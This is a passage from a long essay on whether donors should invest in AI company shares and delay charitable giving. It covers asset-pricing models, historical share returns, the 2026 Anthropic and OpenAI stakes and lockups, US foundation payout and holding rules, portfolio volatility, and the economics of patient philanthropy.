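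In the model, there is a small chance each year of a singularity, a sudden jump in what AI can produce. Total consumption then rises by 50%, but the share that goes to ordinary households halves, so they consume 25% less than before. The dividends of AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, and those of other companies by only 20%. With θ at 4, as in the paper, a dollar is worth about three times as much to a household after such a loss. AI shares therefore pay most when households most need the money, and households pay extra for them:

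| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares | Ratio | Ratio if a fifth of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Paying twice as much for each dollar of dividends lowers the expected return. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, the model's settings imply that AI shares earn about 7.3% a year on average and other shares about 9.9%. AI shares gain about 150% in the year of a singularity, while other shares gain 32%, but in ordinary years AI shares earn 5.8% and other shares 9.7%. There is a 90% chance that ten years pass without a singularity, in which case $1 billion grows to $1.8 billion in AI shares and $2.5 billion in other shares.

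The extra price exists because households can't fully insure themselves by buying listed shares. If they could also buy founders' stakes and shares in companies that don't exist yet, most of the extra price would disappear. Taxing the owners of AI to support households would also shrink it.

Maresca's 2026 model implies the opposite, because its shareholders are the people who get rich from AI. The equity premium in that model widens to more than 20 percentage points. The two models therefore differ in who sets the price of AI shares. AI shares should earn less than the market if the price is set mostly by savers who are worried about their jobs, and more if it is set mostly by wealthy investors whose fortunes already depend on AI. In reality both groups own AI shares, and I don't know of a good estimate of which affects the price more.

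The evidence for the model doesn't settle the question either. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits a growing demand for insurance but, as the paper acknowledges, fits faster profit growth equally well. If Chen's account is right, buying AI shares means paying for insurance against lost wages, which a foundation doesn't need because it earns no wages.

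### Growth and share returns since 1900

Countries with faster economic growth did not reliably have higher share returns in the twentieth century. Ritter (2005), in *Economic growth and equity returns*, compared 16 countries between 1900 and 2002 and found a correlation of −0.37 between growth in output per person and real share returns. Output per person grew fastest in Japan, at 2.9% a year, and slowest in South Africa, at 0.9%, but real share returns were 4.1% a year in Japan and 6.7% in South Africa. Over 103 years, $1 invested in shares grew to about $63 in Japan and about $800 in South Africa, after inflation.

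With only 16 countries, a correlation of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16), so these data don't show that growth is bad for shareholders. But they do make a strong positive link hard to believe, as do other samples. Marginal Revolution's *Growth and Stocks Seem Unrelated* (2005) lists two shorter samples from the same study. *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors* (Hsu, Ritter and colleagues, 2022) extends the long sample to 2019 and adds more countries.

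| Countries | Period | Correlation between growth per person and real share returns |
|---|---|---|
| 16, mostly rich | 1900–2002 | −0.37 |
| 19, mostly rich | 1970–2002 | −0.08 |
| 13 others | 1988–2002 | 0.02 |
| 21 developed markets | 1900–2019 | −0.31 |
| 15 emerging markets | 1988–2019 | 0.19 |

Hsu and colleagues note that the link looks stronger for growth in total output than for growth per person, partly because South Africa's population grew more than tenfold. The 30% threshold for explosive growth refers to total output, so the table may be slightly too pessimistic here.

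Ritter's explanation is that when an economy grows by building more factories, the people who fund them own the resulting profits. Existing shareholders gain nothing if the money comes from new investors in new companies. In the United States, output per person grew about sixfold over the 20th century, while real dividends per share less than doubled, though changes in which companies belong to the share index exaggerate that gap. American shareholders still earned 6.3% a year, but much of that came from dividends that companies were already able to pay.

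Share returns track growth in earnings per share more closely than they track national economic growth. Hsu and colleagues found that, across the 15 emerging markets from 1996 to 2019, share returns had a correlation of 0.54 with growth in earnings per share and 0.27 with growth in output per person. The relationship with earnings is still rough, as Brazilian shares returned 9.9% a year over that period while earnings per share fell by 7.2% a year.

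Investors may also overpay for growth they expect. Ritter cites the economist David Romer's argument that expected growth should lower share prices relative to profits by raising the discount rate. But Ritter thinks investors generally pay higher prices relative to profits when they expect fast growth, which lowers their returns.

This history may be a poor guide to transformative AI. The growth rates in Ritter's sample differ by only two percentage points, and the largest companies in each country sell to the whole world. In the past, much of the gain from growth went to workers, and that would change if AI replaced them. If the 64% of output that workers receive in Maresca's 2025 model went to the owners of capital instead, the owners' income would almost triple without any growth. But landlords and electricity producers own capital too, so the extra income would not necessarily go to the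 owners of AI companies.

### Computers, the internet and railways

A new technology can also lower share prices for years before it raises them. *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that computers did this because large, established companies held on to older technology. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) summarises the evidence. The value of all listed American companies fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for about ten years. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, but Microsoft did not list its shares until 1986. By 1996, the market was worth 132% of GDP, and companies that were already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise since 1981.

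Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, think that shares crashed in 1973–74 because investors foresaw that new companies would replace the old ones. The usual explanation is the rise in oil prices, but Jovanovic points out that shares fell most in industries that used a lot of information technology, and no more than average in industries that used a lot of oil. The claim is still bold, because it means investors anticipated a boom that started about a decade later. The slow arrival of new companies is much less disputable, and it matters for a donor today because some of the companies that profit most from AI may not exist yet.

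New companies can be excellent investments. Those that joined the American stock market in the 1920s, when electricity and cars were spreading, were worth almost $1.5 trillion in 1998, far more than the companies from any other decade before the 1960s. Many of their first shareholders had to hold their shares through the crash of 1929 and the Great Depression to benefit. Jovanovic expected the surviving internet companies to make up for the failures in the same way. Investors who bought internet shares when his article appeared in June 2000 would have suffered large losses over the next two years.

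*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) reports that the NASDAQ index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then lost three quarters of its value by October 2002, returning to its 1996 level. Productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004, so the internet was beginning to make the economy more productive just after its shareholders had taken these losses.

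In their model, this can happen even if investors are rational. At first, a new technology is so small that its failure would hurt only the people who invested in it. They can spread that risk, so they accept an ordinary return and pay a high price. As the whole economy comes to depend on the technology, its failure would hurt everybody, so investors want a higher return for bearing the risk. This pushes the price down and can eventually outweigh good news about profits.

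One piece of evidence is that the NASDAQ's beta doubled from 1 to 2 between 1997 and mid-2002. Beta here is the percentage by which the NASDAQ typically moved when the rest of the market moved by 1%. Pástor and Veronesi find something similar for American railways, whose shares fell more than others up to and during 1857, shortly after the first railway bridge crossed the Mississippi.

In the textbook model of share returns, a share's expected return above the safe rate is its beta times the equity premium. If the premium is 5 percentage points, a share with a beta of 2 should earn 10 points more than a safe bond and 5 points more than the average share. AI shares could beat the market for this reason even if they are correctly priced. But in this model a donor could get the same expected return as a share with a beta of 2 by borrowing to buy twice as much of an ordinary index fund, so AI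 shares would have no special advantage.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model and found that share prices fall only if society must decide on a single fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can turn certain rejection into immediate adoption, so the risk jumps. If people can choose when to adopt, the risk rises gradually and share prices climb throughout. The theory also requires expected profits to rise while share prices fall, but the profits of NASDAQ companies fell along with their share prices after 2000.

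This criticism seems right to me, so disappointing profits are the more likely cause of the internet crash. Gutierrez and Ready found in March 2026 that the profits and share prices of AI companies were rising together. That is reassuring about why share prices have risen so far, but profits can still disappoint later, as they did for internet companies.

### Who keeps the profits

The share in the first example pays $10 if transformative AI arrives, which assumes that shareholders keep a good part of what AI produces. If they would get only $1.50, a price of $1 implies a 50% chance of transformative AI instead of 5%, and the buyer who thinks the chance is 50% has no advantage over the market. A low price can therefore mean that investors doubt AI will be transformative, or that they expect someone else to get the money.

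Customers could get most of the gains from AI instead of shareholders. If Ben's AI system does a job worth $100 to a customer and costs $10 to run, he can charge almost $100 as long as nobody else has such a system. If a rival builds an equally good one, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $10, and the customer will keep most of the gain. The economy produces just as much in both cases. Ritter argues that new technology raises profits only for companies with lasting monopolies, which are rare. Air travel, for instance, grew enormously in the 20th century, but airline owners did not get rich. Railways made up 63% of the American stock market's value in 1900 and 0.2% about a century later.

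The profits could also go to companies whose shares the public can't buy. Chow and colleagues gave OpenAI as an example in 2023, and it is still unlisted. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public until next year. By the time such a company lists, its early investors may have collected most of the gain.

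Even the shareholders of a successful listed company may have to share its growth with new shareholders. According to Ortutay, Anthropic has signed deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, and it was still unprofitable under standard accounting rules when it listed. If it paid the whole bill by selling shares at the offer price of $83, it would have to add almost 11 billion shares to the existing 18 billion or so. Today's owners would hold about 62% of the company. They wouldn't lose money on the sale, because the company would receive $83 for each new share, but the company's total value could rise by 60% while the value of each share stayed the same. In practice, Anthropic will presumably pay for much of its computing out of revenue or with loans.

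Shareholders could also lose profits that companies give away or governments take. When Chow and colleagues wrote their draft, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, and there were proposals for AI developers to promise to donate any profits above some threshold. Chow and colleagues also think it plausible that a government would nationalise a company that developed transformative AI, or at least try to. A high tax on AI profits would have a similar effect on shareholders, and mass unemployment would make such a tax more popular.

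All these limits matter most when AI succeeds. A government is unlikely to seize a company whose products disappoint, and a cap on profits has no effect if profits stay below it. The limits therefore reduce the $10 payoff but not the $0.50 payoff. If a tax took half of the $10, the buyer who correctly believes AI has a 50% chance of success would expect $2.75 instead of $5.25.

### AI share prices in late 2026

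AI companies can have huge market values without their shares being expensive. Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) reports that Nvidia was close to $6 trillion in early October, while its valuation relative to profits was near its lowest in several years. Its profits had been growing faster than its share price. Nvidia had also announced the largest share buyback in history, while Anthropic was preparing to sell new shares.

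ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives these market values for 19 November, the day of Anthropic's listing:

| Company | Market value |
|---|---|
| Apple | $5.1 trillion |
| Microsoft | $3.8 trillion |
| Nvidia | $3.6 trillion |
| SpaceX | $1.95 trillion |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion |

Nvidia lost about 40% of its value in six weeks, during which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was ousted. After the company reinstated him, it gained more than $950 billion in a single day, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026). Whether Huang keeps his job seems unlikely to change the chance of transformative AI by much. Investors can avoid this kind of risk by owning many companies, so a donor with everything in Nvidia would have borne it without any extra expected return.

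Anthropic's price has been unsteady too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had lowered its own target for a private sale to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to ABC News, and reached a record $118.86 on 3 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026). The latter article puts the company's value at $1.57 trillion, apparently by leaving out some of its shares. At the same price, the share count behind the ABC News figures gives a value of about $2.1 trillion.

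A company without earnings has no price-earnings ratio, so a buyer at $118.86 has to rely on guesses about the distant future. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $20 trillion in today's money if transformative AI arrived and $1 trillion if it didn't. Ignoring discounting and risk again, the price implies about a 6% chance of transformative AI. If competition and taxes would limit the first figure to $5 trillion, the same price implies a chance of about 28%. A donor who puts the chance at 20% should see the shares as a bargain in the first case and as overpriced in the second.

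## Could a foundation actually earn these returns?

A donor who correctly judges that AI shares are underpriced still has to hold them for years, obey the laws on how charities invest, and eventually turn them into cash. As of December 2026, the donors with the most AI equity have barely begun to sell.

### What the largest holders own

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to the tax filing that Slashdot describes. By the end of that year, it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion.

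OpenAI's valuation has risen a lot since then. Earlier in 2026, the company bought back $7 billion of shares from its employees at a valuation of $852 billion (Сарычева, *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*). In November, it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion at the first valuation and $325 billion at the second. Both figures leave out the share rights, but they also assume that the foundation still owns 26%, which sales of new shares have probably reduced.

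Until OpenAI lists its shares, the foundation can sell only to private investors or to OpenAI itself.

Anthropic's seven cofounders each own about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026). At the last private price before the listing, their shares were worth about $99 billion in total (Sataua, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026). At the offer price of $83, the 80% they have pledged to give away was alone worth $112 billion (ABC News, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). The pledged shares were worth about $110 billion on 24 November, when the stock closed at $81.91, and about $160 billion at its record price nine days later.

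The founders have sold very little. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). That was about 1.4% of each founder's shares, and together the seven received just under $2 billion in cash before tax.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. But ABC News reports that many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. They therefore can't donate those shares now for a charity to sell. Once they can give, Anthropic will match their donations with its own stock.

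These restrictions matter much less to a donor who wants to wait. Someone who plans to keep the shares for ten years loses almost nothing if they can't sell in the first year. The restrictions hurt people who want to give immediately or who would rather not have nearly all their money in one company.

### Would a large sale push the price down?

Anthropic sold about 1.13 billion shares in its offering, only about 8.4% of its total. In MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), fund manager Michael Kramer lists the dates when existing holders may sell more. Up to 303 million shares become available on 15 December, another 303 million on 5 January, and 353 million more on each of 19 January and 2 February. Together with the shares employees could sell on the first day, these would bring the total available to about 2.75 billion. Another 1.7 billion become available after the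 company reports its 2026 results. Kramer expects the new supply to put downward pressure on the share price.

However, these dates are published in the prospectus. If investors were sure that the price would drop on 15 December, they would sell on 14 December, and the drop would come early. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) studied almost 2,000 such dates and found an average fall of only 1.5% over three days. Anthropic is far larger than the companies in that sample, so its shares could easily fall by more, but supply alone seems unlikely to cause a long decline.

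The founders' pledge covers about 1.34 billion shares, more than the entire offering. Traders often estimate the effect of a big sale by multiplying the typical daily price movement by the square root of the sale's size, measured in days of normal trading. Suppose investors trade 100 million Anthropic shares on a normal day and the price typically moves by 3.8%. Selling a tenth of the pledged shares would then push the price down by about 4%, and selling all of them by about 14%. The second estimate is rougher because the rule is based on much smaller sales and doesn't account for what buyers might infer from founders selling almost everything.

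A 14% discount would be a large loss for a donor who hopes to earn 5% a year, but it would hardly matter to one who expects to multiply the money by ten, since they would still end up with 8.6 times the original amount.

The OpenAI Foundation would have more trouble turning its shares into cash. To give away 5% of a $325 billion stake in a year, it would need about $16 billion, which is more than OpenAI reportedly raised from investors in November and more than twice what it paid employees for their shares. The foundation could give shares directly to other charities, but they would face the same shortage of buyers. A stock market listing would make the shares much easier to sell.

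### A smaller share of a bigger company

Donors can easily overestimate their returns if they extrapolate from a company's total value, which is the figure news reports usually give. Suppose OpenAI's value rises tenfold in ten years, from $1.25 trillion to $12.5 trillion, while the number of shares grows by 5% a year. The foundation's stake would shrink from 26% to 16%, so the value of its holding would grow about sixfold instead of tenfold. Its rights to further shares would make up some of the difference.

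Anthropic has promised many new shares to employees and lenders. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, puts the company's value in late November at $1.08 trillion counting only existing shares and $1.5 trillion including the promised ones. The founders own about 12% by the first count and about 9% by the second, but their holding is worth the same either way because its value depends on the price per share.

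### The rules for charities

US law distinguishes private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, from public charities, which generally need broader support. Slashdot notes that the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation. This frees it from most of the rules that people have in mind when they say that foundations can't wait:

| | Private foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
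|---|---|---|
| Minimum payout | About 5% of investment assets a year | None |
| Stake in one business | At most 20% of the votes, including those of insiders | No such limit |
| Risky investments | Penalty tax if an investment jeopardises the foundation's purpose | No such tax, but state law requires prudence |
| Tax on investment income | 1.39% | Generally none |

A 5% payout on the OpenAI Foundation's assets at the end of 2025 would have been more than $8 billion a year. The foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, though the company's restructuring wasn't complete until October. It has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That is far below 5% of its assets, so the foundation is keeping nearly all of its money for later, whether or not it has chosen to.

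If the foundation became a private foundation, its 26% stake would probably break the 20% limit. To get down to 20%, it would need to sell shares worth about $75 billion at the November valuation. It could keep control of OpenAI, because that control comes from its right to appoint the company's board.

The 20% limit could become a problem for Anthropic's seven founders if they all gave to a single foundation. Lee reports that they have 50.1% of the votes, or about 7% each if split equally. The law adds a foundation's votes to those of its large donors, their families and its managers. If each founder set up a separate foundation, each would be well below 20%. A joint foundation would have all seven founders' votes counted with its own, and it could keep no more than 2% of the company in the long run. The founders' pledge is about 10% of existing shares. The foundation would normally have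 five years to sell the excess, and the tax authorities could allow another five because the gift was so large.

The penalty for risky investments is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because it doesn't apply to shares that a foundation receives as a gift. A founder's foundation could therefore keep its donated Anthropic stock. The penalty is more of a concern for a foundation that wants to bet cash on AI. Regulators look especially closely at trading with borrowed money and at short selling, which is how investors bet against long-term bonds.

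The 1.39% tax doesn't cost much either. A foundation that sold $1 billion of founders' shares, which cost almost nothing when the company issued them, would owe about $14 million. A founder who sold the same shares personally before donating the money would owe more than 20% in federal tax. Donors who want to wait can therefore save a lot of tax by giving the shares to a foundation early.

Laws in most states also require charities to diversify their investments, unless a charity reasonably decides that special circumstances make it better not to. The OpenAI Foundation has an obvious argument for an exception, since overseeing OpenAI is part of its purpose. That justifies keeping enough shares to have influence, but it is a much weaker reason to keep more than $300 billion in them.

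### What a 5% payout costs

Suppose a private foundation starts with $1 billion, earns 20% a year and pays out 5% of its assets at the end of each year. Its assets grow by 14% a year, because 1.20 × 0.95 is 1.14. After ten years it has $3.7 billion, compared with $6.2 billion if it had paid out nothing.

The payout rule leaves the foundation with $2.5 billion less, but the foundation has given away almost $1.2 billion along the way. The payout is a loss only to the extent that those grants did less good than larger ones would have done later. At ordinary returns, the rule leaves little room for growth. A foundation that earned 7% a year would have $1.18 billion after ten years instead of $1.97 billion.

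A donor who plans ahead can avoid most of this. Donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants, have no minimum payout, though the 20% limit still applies. A private foundation can generally meet its 5% payout requirement by giving to one of these funds. Anthropic already works with companies that run them.

### A high average and a low median

Volatility is a bigger problem, and legal work can't remove it. Suppose an AI share either rises by 85% or falls by 35% each year, with equal chances. Its average return is 25% a year. But $1 grows to $1.85 after a good year and then falls to $1.20 after a bad one, which is growth of less than 10% a year. Growth is lower than the average return because the 35% loss applies to $1.85 rather than the original $1.

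If returns follow a bell curve instead, and we treat them as continuously compounded, the median growth rate is

median growth = expected return − ½ × volatility²

With an expected return of 25% and a volatility of 60%, this gives 0.25 − 0.18, or 7% a year. A volatility of 60% means that the yearly return typically differs from its average by about 60 percentage points. Such volatility isn't extreme for a single AI company, given that Anthropic's shares rose 35% in the week to 2 December.

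After ten years, a $1 billion holding would be worth $12.2 billion on average, but its median value would be $2 billion, and the foundation would have a 36% chance of ending up with less than it started with.

Selling some of the shares would raise the median. The table assumes that the foundation puts the rest of its money into safe bonds at a real return of 3% and keeps the proportions fixed by selling shares after they rise and buying more after they fall.

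| Share of the money in the AI company | Average after ten years | Median after ten years | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12.2 billion | $2.0 billion | 36% |
| 60% | $5.1 billion | $2.6 billion | 20% |
| 30% | $2.6 billion | $2.2 billion | 8% |
| 0% | $1.35 billion | $1.35 billion | 0% |

Even the 30% portfolio has a higher median than the 100% one. A foundation could do better still by spreading the money over many AI companies, but their shares tend to fall together, so this would remove only some of the volatility.

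### Should a donor care about the median?

Someone who wants to do as much good as possible can reply that the median is irrelevant. If each extra dollar spent on malaria nets does as much good as the last, a foundation with $12 billion does 12 times as much good as one with $1 billion. It should then choose the portfolio with the highest average outcome, even though it will probably end up with much less than that average. A family saving for retirement would be foolish to do this, because its hundredth million is worth far less than its first.

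This reply is correct if the good a donor does is proportional to the money. But in the example, about 60% of the expected money comes from the best 5% of outcomes, in which the holding grows at least 46-fold. So each dollar granted has to do as much good when the foundation has $46 billion or more as it did when the foundation had $1 billion.

That is plausible for a small donor to a large cause, but much less so for the OpenAI Foundation. A 46-fold increase would turn its $325 billion into $15 trillion, and it is hard to believe the last trillion would do as much good as the first.

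Small donors can also run into this problem, because the fortunes of AI shareholders rise together. An Anthropic employee with $5 million could hardly use up any cause's good funding opportunities alone, but the problem depends on how much the whole group has to spend on the causes its members support.

The reply also depends on the assumed 25% expected return. If AI shares are already expensive, as they may well be, a foundation could take all this risk for an ordinary return.

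Robert Merton, an economist, worked out in 1969 how an investor should split money between a risky asset and a safe one. Under his assumptions, the best share to put in the risky asset is

(expected return − safe return) / (θ × volatility²)

θ measures how fast the good done by an extra dollar falls as the donor has more to give. With the numbers above and θ at 1, the foundation should hold 61% of its portfolio in the AI company, which also gives the highest median. With θ at 2, the share is 31%. A foundation that keeps everything in the AI company is acting as if θ were about 0.6. If the good it does is exactly proportional to its money, θ is zero and the formula has no upper limit, so the foundation should borrow as much as it can to buy more shares. Very few people who say that donors should care only about the average recommend borrowing that much.

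### Patient donors need no special portfolio

Merton's formula contains no term for pure time preference. If two donors agree about returns and have the same θ, they should hold the same mix of assets, even if one cares as much about people in 2126 as about people today and the other is impatient. The patient donor should give away less each year. Under this formula, a foundation with a century ahead of it has no reason to take more risk on that account.

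The formula assumes that each year's return is independent of the last and that the investor can trade at any moment, neither of which is quite true. Share prices tend slightly to recover after several bad years, which makes shares a little safer to hold for a long time. But in American data from 1872 to 2015, this hardly changes the best portfolio. With θ above 1, an investor with no time preference would have borrowed to hold shares worth at most 1.78 times their wealth, and one who discounted the future by 3% a year would have held 1.74 times. By contrast, Pástor and Stambaugh (2012) point out that shares are riskier over long periods than they look, because nobody knows their true average return and a mistake about it adds up over the years.

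Patient donors might also have an advantage with assets that are hard to sell, because they seldom need cash in a hurry. Private equity funds, which buy whole companies, have earned about three percentage points a year more than listed American shares. But investors could have done as well by borrowing to buy shares in small, cheap listed companies, so there is little sign that the extra return came from holding assets that are hard to sell.

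Private equity appeals to investors partly because its reported prices make it look less risky than it is. When American shares fell by more than 20% in 2022, the average private equity firm reported almost no change in the value of its holdings. OpenAI's valuation similarly changes only when someone buys or sells its shares privately, so the foundation's assets look steadier than Anthropic's shares but aren't necessarily safer.

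Financial advisers often tell young people to take more risk than retired people. This makes sense because young people expect decades of wages, which are usually much safer than shares. Someone with $100,000 in savings and $900,000 in future wages can put all their savings into shares and still have only a tenth of their total wealth in them.

The equivalent for a donor is the money that other people will give to the same causes. If most of that money is already in AI shares, the advice reverses. Suppose a donor with $1 million supports the same work as Anthropic's founders and thinks the group should hold 60% of its money in AI shares. The founders hold far more than that, so the donor brings the group closer to 60% by owning no AI shares. The main exception is if money does the most good in futures where AI shares have soared.

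### What foundations have earned

American university endowments provide the best long record of how large charitable funds invest. They earned an average of 6.8% a year after fees in the ten years to June 2024, according to the annual survey by NACUBO, an association of university finance officers, and the investment firm Commonfund. Over the same period, a global share index returned about 8.4% a year and the S&P 500 about 12.9%. None of these returns is adjusted for inflation. An endowment that began with $1 billion and spent nothing would have grown to $1.9 billion, compared with $3.4 billion if invested in the S&P 500.

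The comparison with the S&P 500 is a bit unfair, because endowments also own bonds and foreign shares, which did much worse in that decade. But it shows how unusual the returns in the case for waiting would be. A tenfold gain would need 26% a year, almost four times what these professionally managed funds earned.

A few foundations have come close to these returns by keeping their money in one company. The Lilly Endowment, which owns a large block of shares in the drugmaker Eli Lilly, grew from roughly $10 billion to $80 billion in the ten years to 2024, while making grants every year. Most of that growth came from the company's diabetes and weight-loss drugs. The Packard Foundation also kept most of its money in the shares its founder had left it, in Hewlett-Packard and a company that split off from it. It lost more than half of its assets when technology shares crashed after 2000, and had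 to cut its grants and staff. Both foundations took the same kind of risk, but the Lilly Endowment is easier to remember because it is now among the largest foundations in the country.

In November 2021, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, set up a fund that invests donations to give away later. Trammell sits on the five-person committee that runs it. Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) reports that donors had contributed £1.52 million and the money had grown to about £1.99 million, a gain of roughly 30%. The gain can't be converted into a yearly return without knowing when each donation arrived.

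The fund invests in a cheap global stock index fund, so it owns AI companies only in proportion to their size. Its plans don't depend on an AI boom. It expects to earn about 7% a year after inflation, which would turn its roughly $2 million into $16 million by 2054 and $128 million by 2084. Founders Pledge also mentions a donation growing 750,000-fold, which would take 200 years at 7% a year. Donors can't count on that, because the fund would have to survive two centuries of wars, taxes and changes of management.

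The fund has also been patient in practice so far. It is meant to make large grants only in extraordinary circumstances, and it has made three small grants, worth $6,600 in total, to establish a record. The fund is a British trust, whereas an American private foundation of the same size would have had to pay out about $129,000 in 2024 alone.

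## When does a high return justify giving later?

A donor should wait as long as the yearly return on the money is higher than the yearly chance of losing the money or its purpose plus the yearly fall in the good a dollar does. Suppose a foundation earns 7% a year, has a 1% chance each year of losing its fund, and expects a dollar to do 4% less good each year. Waiting a year then increases the good it does by about 2%. If a dollar did 8% less good each year, waiting a year would reduce the good it does by about 2%. This is the earlier condition, R × V > 1, applied one year at a time.

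A fund loses its purpose if its trustees stop caring about the donor's aims, or if nobody is left to help. The second risk is harder to estimate, and researchers have disagreed mostly about how to estimate it.

### Hanson and Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson used to say that donors should wait if interest rates are higher than economic growth. In *If More Now, Less Later* (2013), he replaced this with a weaker condition. If people will need help as much in the future as they do now, any positive real interest rate is enough.

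His argument starts with ordinary savers. Someone who saves a dollar could have spent it on medicine or on learning a skill, which might also have helped them later. They save it because they expect saving to help them more later. So unless the recipients of charity save nothing and borrow as much as they can, a donor will help them more in the future by investing the money first than by giving it now.

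That exception could cover many of the people donors most want to help, since very poor people often have no savings and can't get cheap loans. Hanson accepts that a donor might want to help such people now, but replies that if others will be in the same position later, the donor can help more of them by waiting. He assumes that the need will stay as great, which would be false if an AI boom made the recipients rich.

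The charity evaluator GiveWell objects that good done today may "earn interest" too, because people who get help are better able to help others. Christiano (2013), in *Giving now vs. later*, replies that this growth eventually slows to the growth rate of the whole economy.

Suppose farmers can earn 20% a year on a $1,000 gift for five years, after which the benefits spread through an economy growing at 3%. After 30 years the gift has added $5,210. If the donor first invests the money for a year at 7%, the farmers get $1,070, but the money has one year less to grow at 3%. By the same date it has added $5,412. Waiting adds more because the donor's 7% return is higher than the economy's 3% growth. The farmers' 20% return doesn't affect the comparison, because they earn it for five years either way.

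The result changes if the opportunity is disappearing. If farmers who got the money a year later could earn 20% for only four years, the delayed gift would add just $4,646. Christiano therefore advises giving now only if the total benefit per dollar is falling faster than the market return minus economic growth.

An AI boom might not widen the gap between the return and the growth rate. Under the plain Ramsey rule, with θ at 1, ρ at 1% and no extinction risk, the return is one percentage point above growth whether the economy grows by 2% or by 30%.

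### Gaining from other people's impatience

That last percentage point comes from pure time preference. Christiano reportedly argued at a donors' weekend in about 2014 that it gives patient donors a reason to wait, and Trammell published the argument in 2018. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) discuss it at length with Trammell in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on patient philanthropy.

Suppose Ben will be a little richer next year, so that $1.02 will then do him as much good as $1 does now. Because he is also impatient, he won't give up $1 today for less than $1.05 next year. If most investors are like Ben, the market pays about 5%. A donor who cares equally about Ben's welfare in both years can invest $1, give him $1.05 next year, and do about 3% more good. If these numbers stayed the same, waiting 50 years would more than quadruple the good the dollar does.

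Land prices illustrate how little most people pay for the distant future. Trammell says that a 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright. Someone who bought land and immediately sold such a lease would therefore pay about 10% of the full price, on net, for the right to use the land once the lease ends.

Trammell also gives an extreme example in which investors get 2% richer every year, making them about 250 times richer after 279 years. Over that time, a dollar invested at 4.4% grows to about $165,000. He calculates that giving this money to those extremely rich people would do slightly more good than giving $1 to the world's poorest people today. He uses the example to show that even if the poor catch up quickly, the cost of doing good can't outpace investment returns forever, not to recommend such gifts. But it assumes we can work out what money is worth to people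 250 times richer than anyone we have data on.

Taken literally, the argument implies that the donor should never give. Trammell answers that the opportunity eventually ends, for example because patient investors come to own so much that interest rates fall, or because the world is about to end.

Patient donors can also gain from other donors' impatience. Suppose impatient donors have $99 million for a cause and give away 8% of it each year, while a patient donor has $1 million and gives nothing. If everyone earns 5% a year, the impatient donors will have about $3 million left after a century, and the patient donor will have about $131 million. The patient donor can then support the cause when hardly anyone else does.

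*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) finds that a patient donor gains more from following their own spending schedule, instead of a less patient one, when they start with a smaller share of the money. But impatient donors can respond by spending even faster, because they know someone else will pay later. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) concludes that the patient donor should often invest everything until they are rich enough to pay the others to spend more slowly.

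He applied this reasoning to COVID-19 early in the pandemic. Most of the damage would happen within a few years, so governments and impatient donors were already willing to pay, and he thought patient donors should keep waiting. The model works much less well if the other donors are waiting too, as many holders of AI shares may be.

### Why most of the boom cancels out

The rule for waiting and the Ramsey rule fit together neatly. Suppose investors' consumption grows at g and that of the donor's beneficiaries at g_b. The investment earns ρ + δ + θg. The donor subtracts δ, the yearly chance that humanity dies out and leaves nobody to help, and θg_b, the yearly fall in the good that a dollar does for the beneficiaries. The value of waiting therefore grows each year at

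(ρ + δ + θg) − δ − θg_b = ρ + θ(g − g_b)

Extinction risk cancels because the interest rate already compensates lenders for it. If the beneficiaries share fully in economic growth, g_b equals g and the growth terms cancel too. The donor then gains only ρ from waiting, the part of the interest rate that compensates other people for their impatience, however fast the economy grows.

With θ at 1, ρ at 1% and growth of 30%, the return is 31% if we ignore extinction. A dollar becomes about $4.70 after five years. The table shows how much good that money does, measured in dollars given today:

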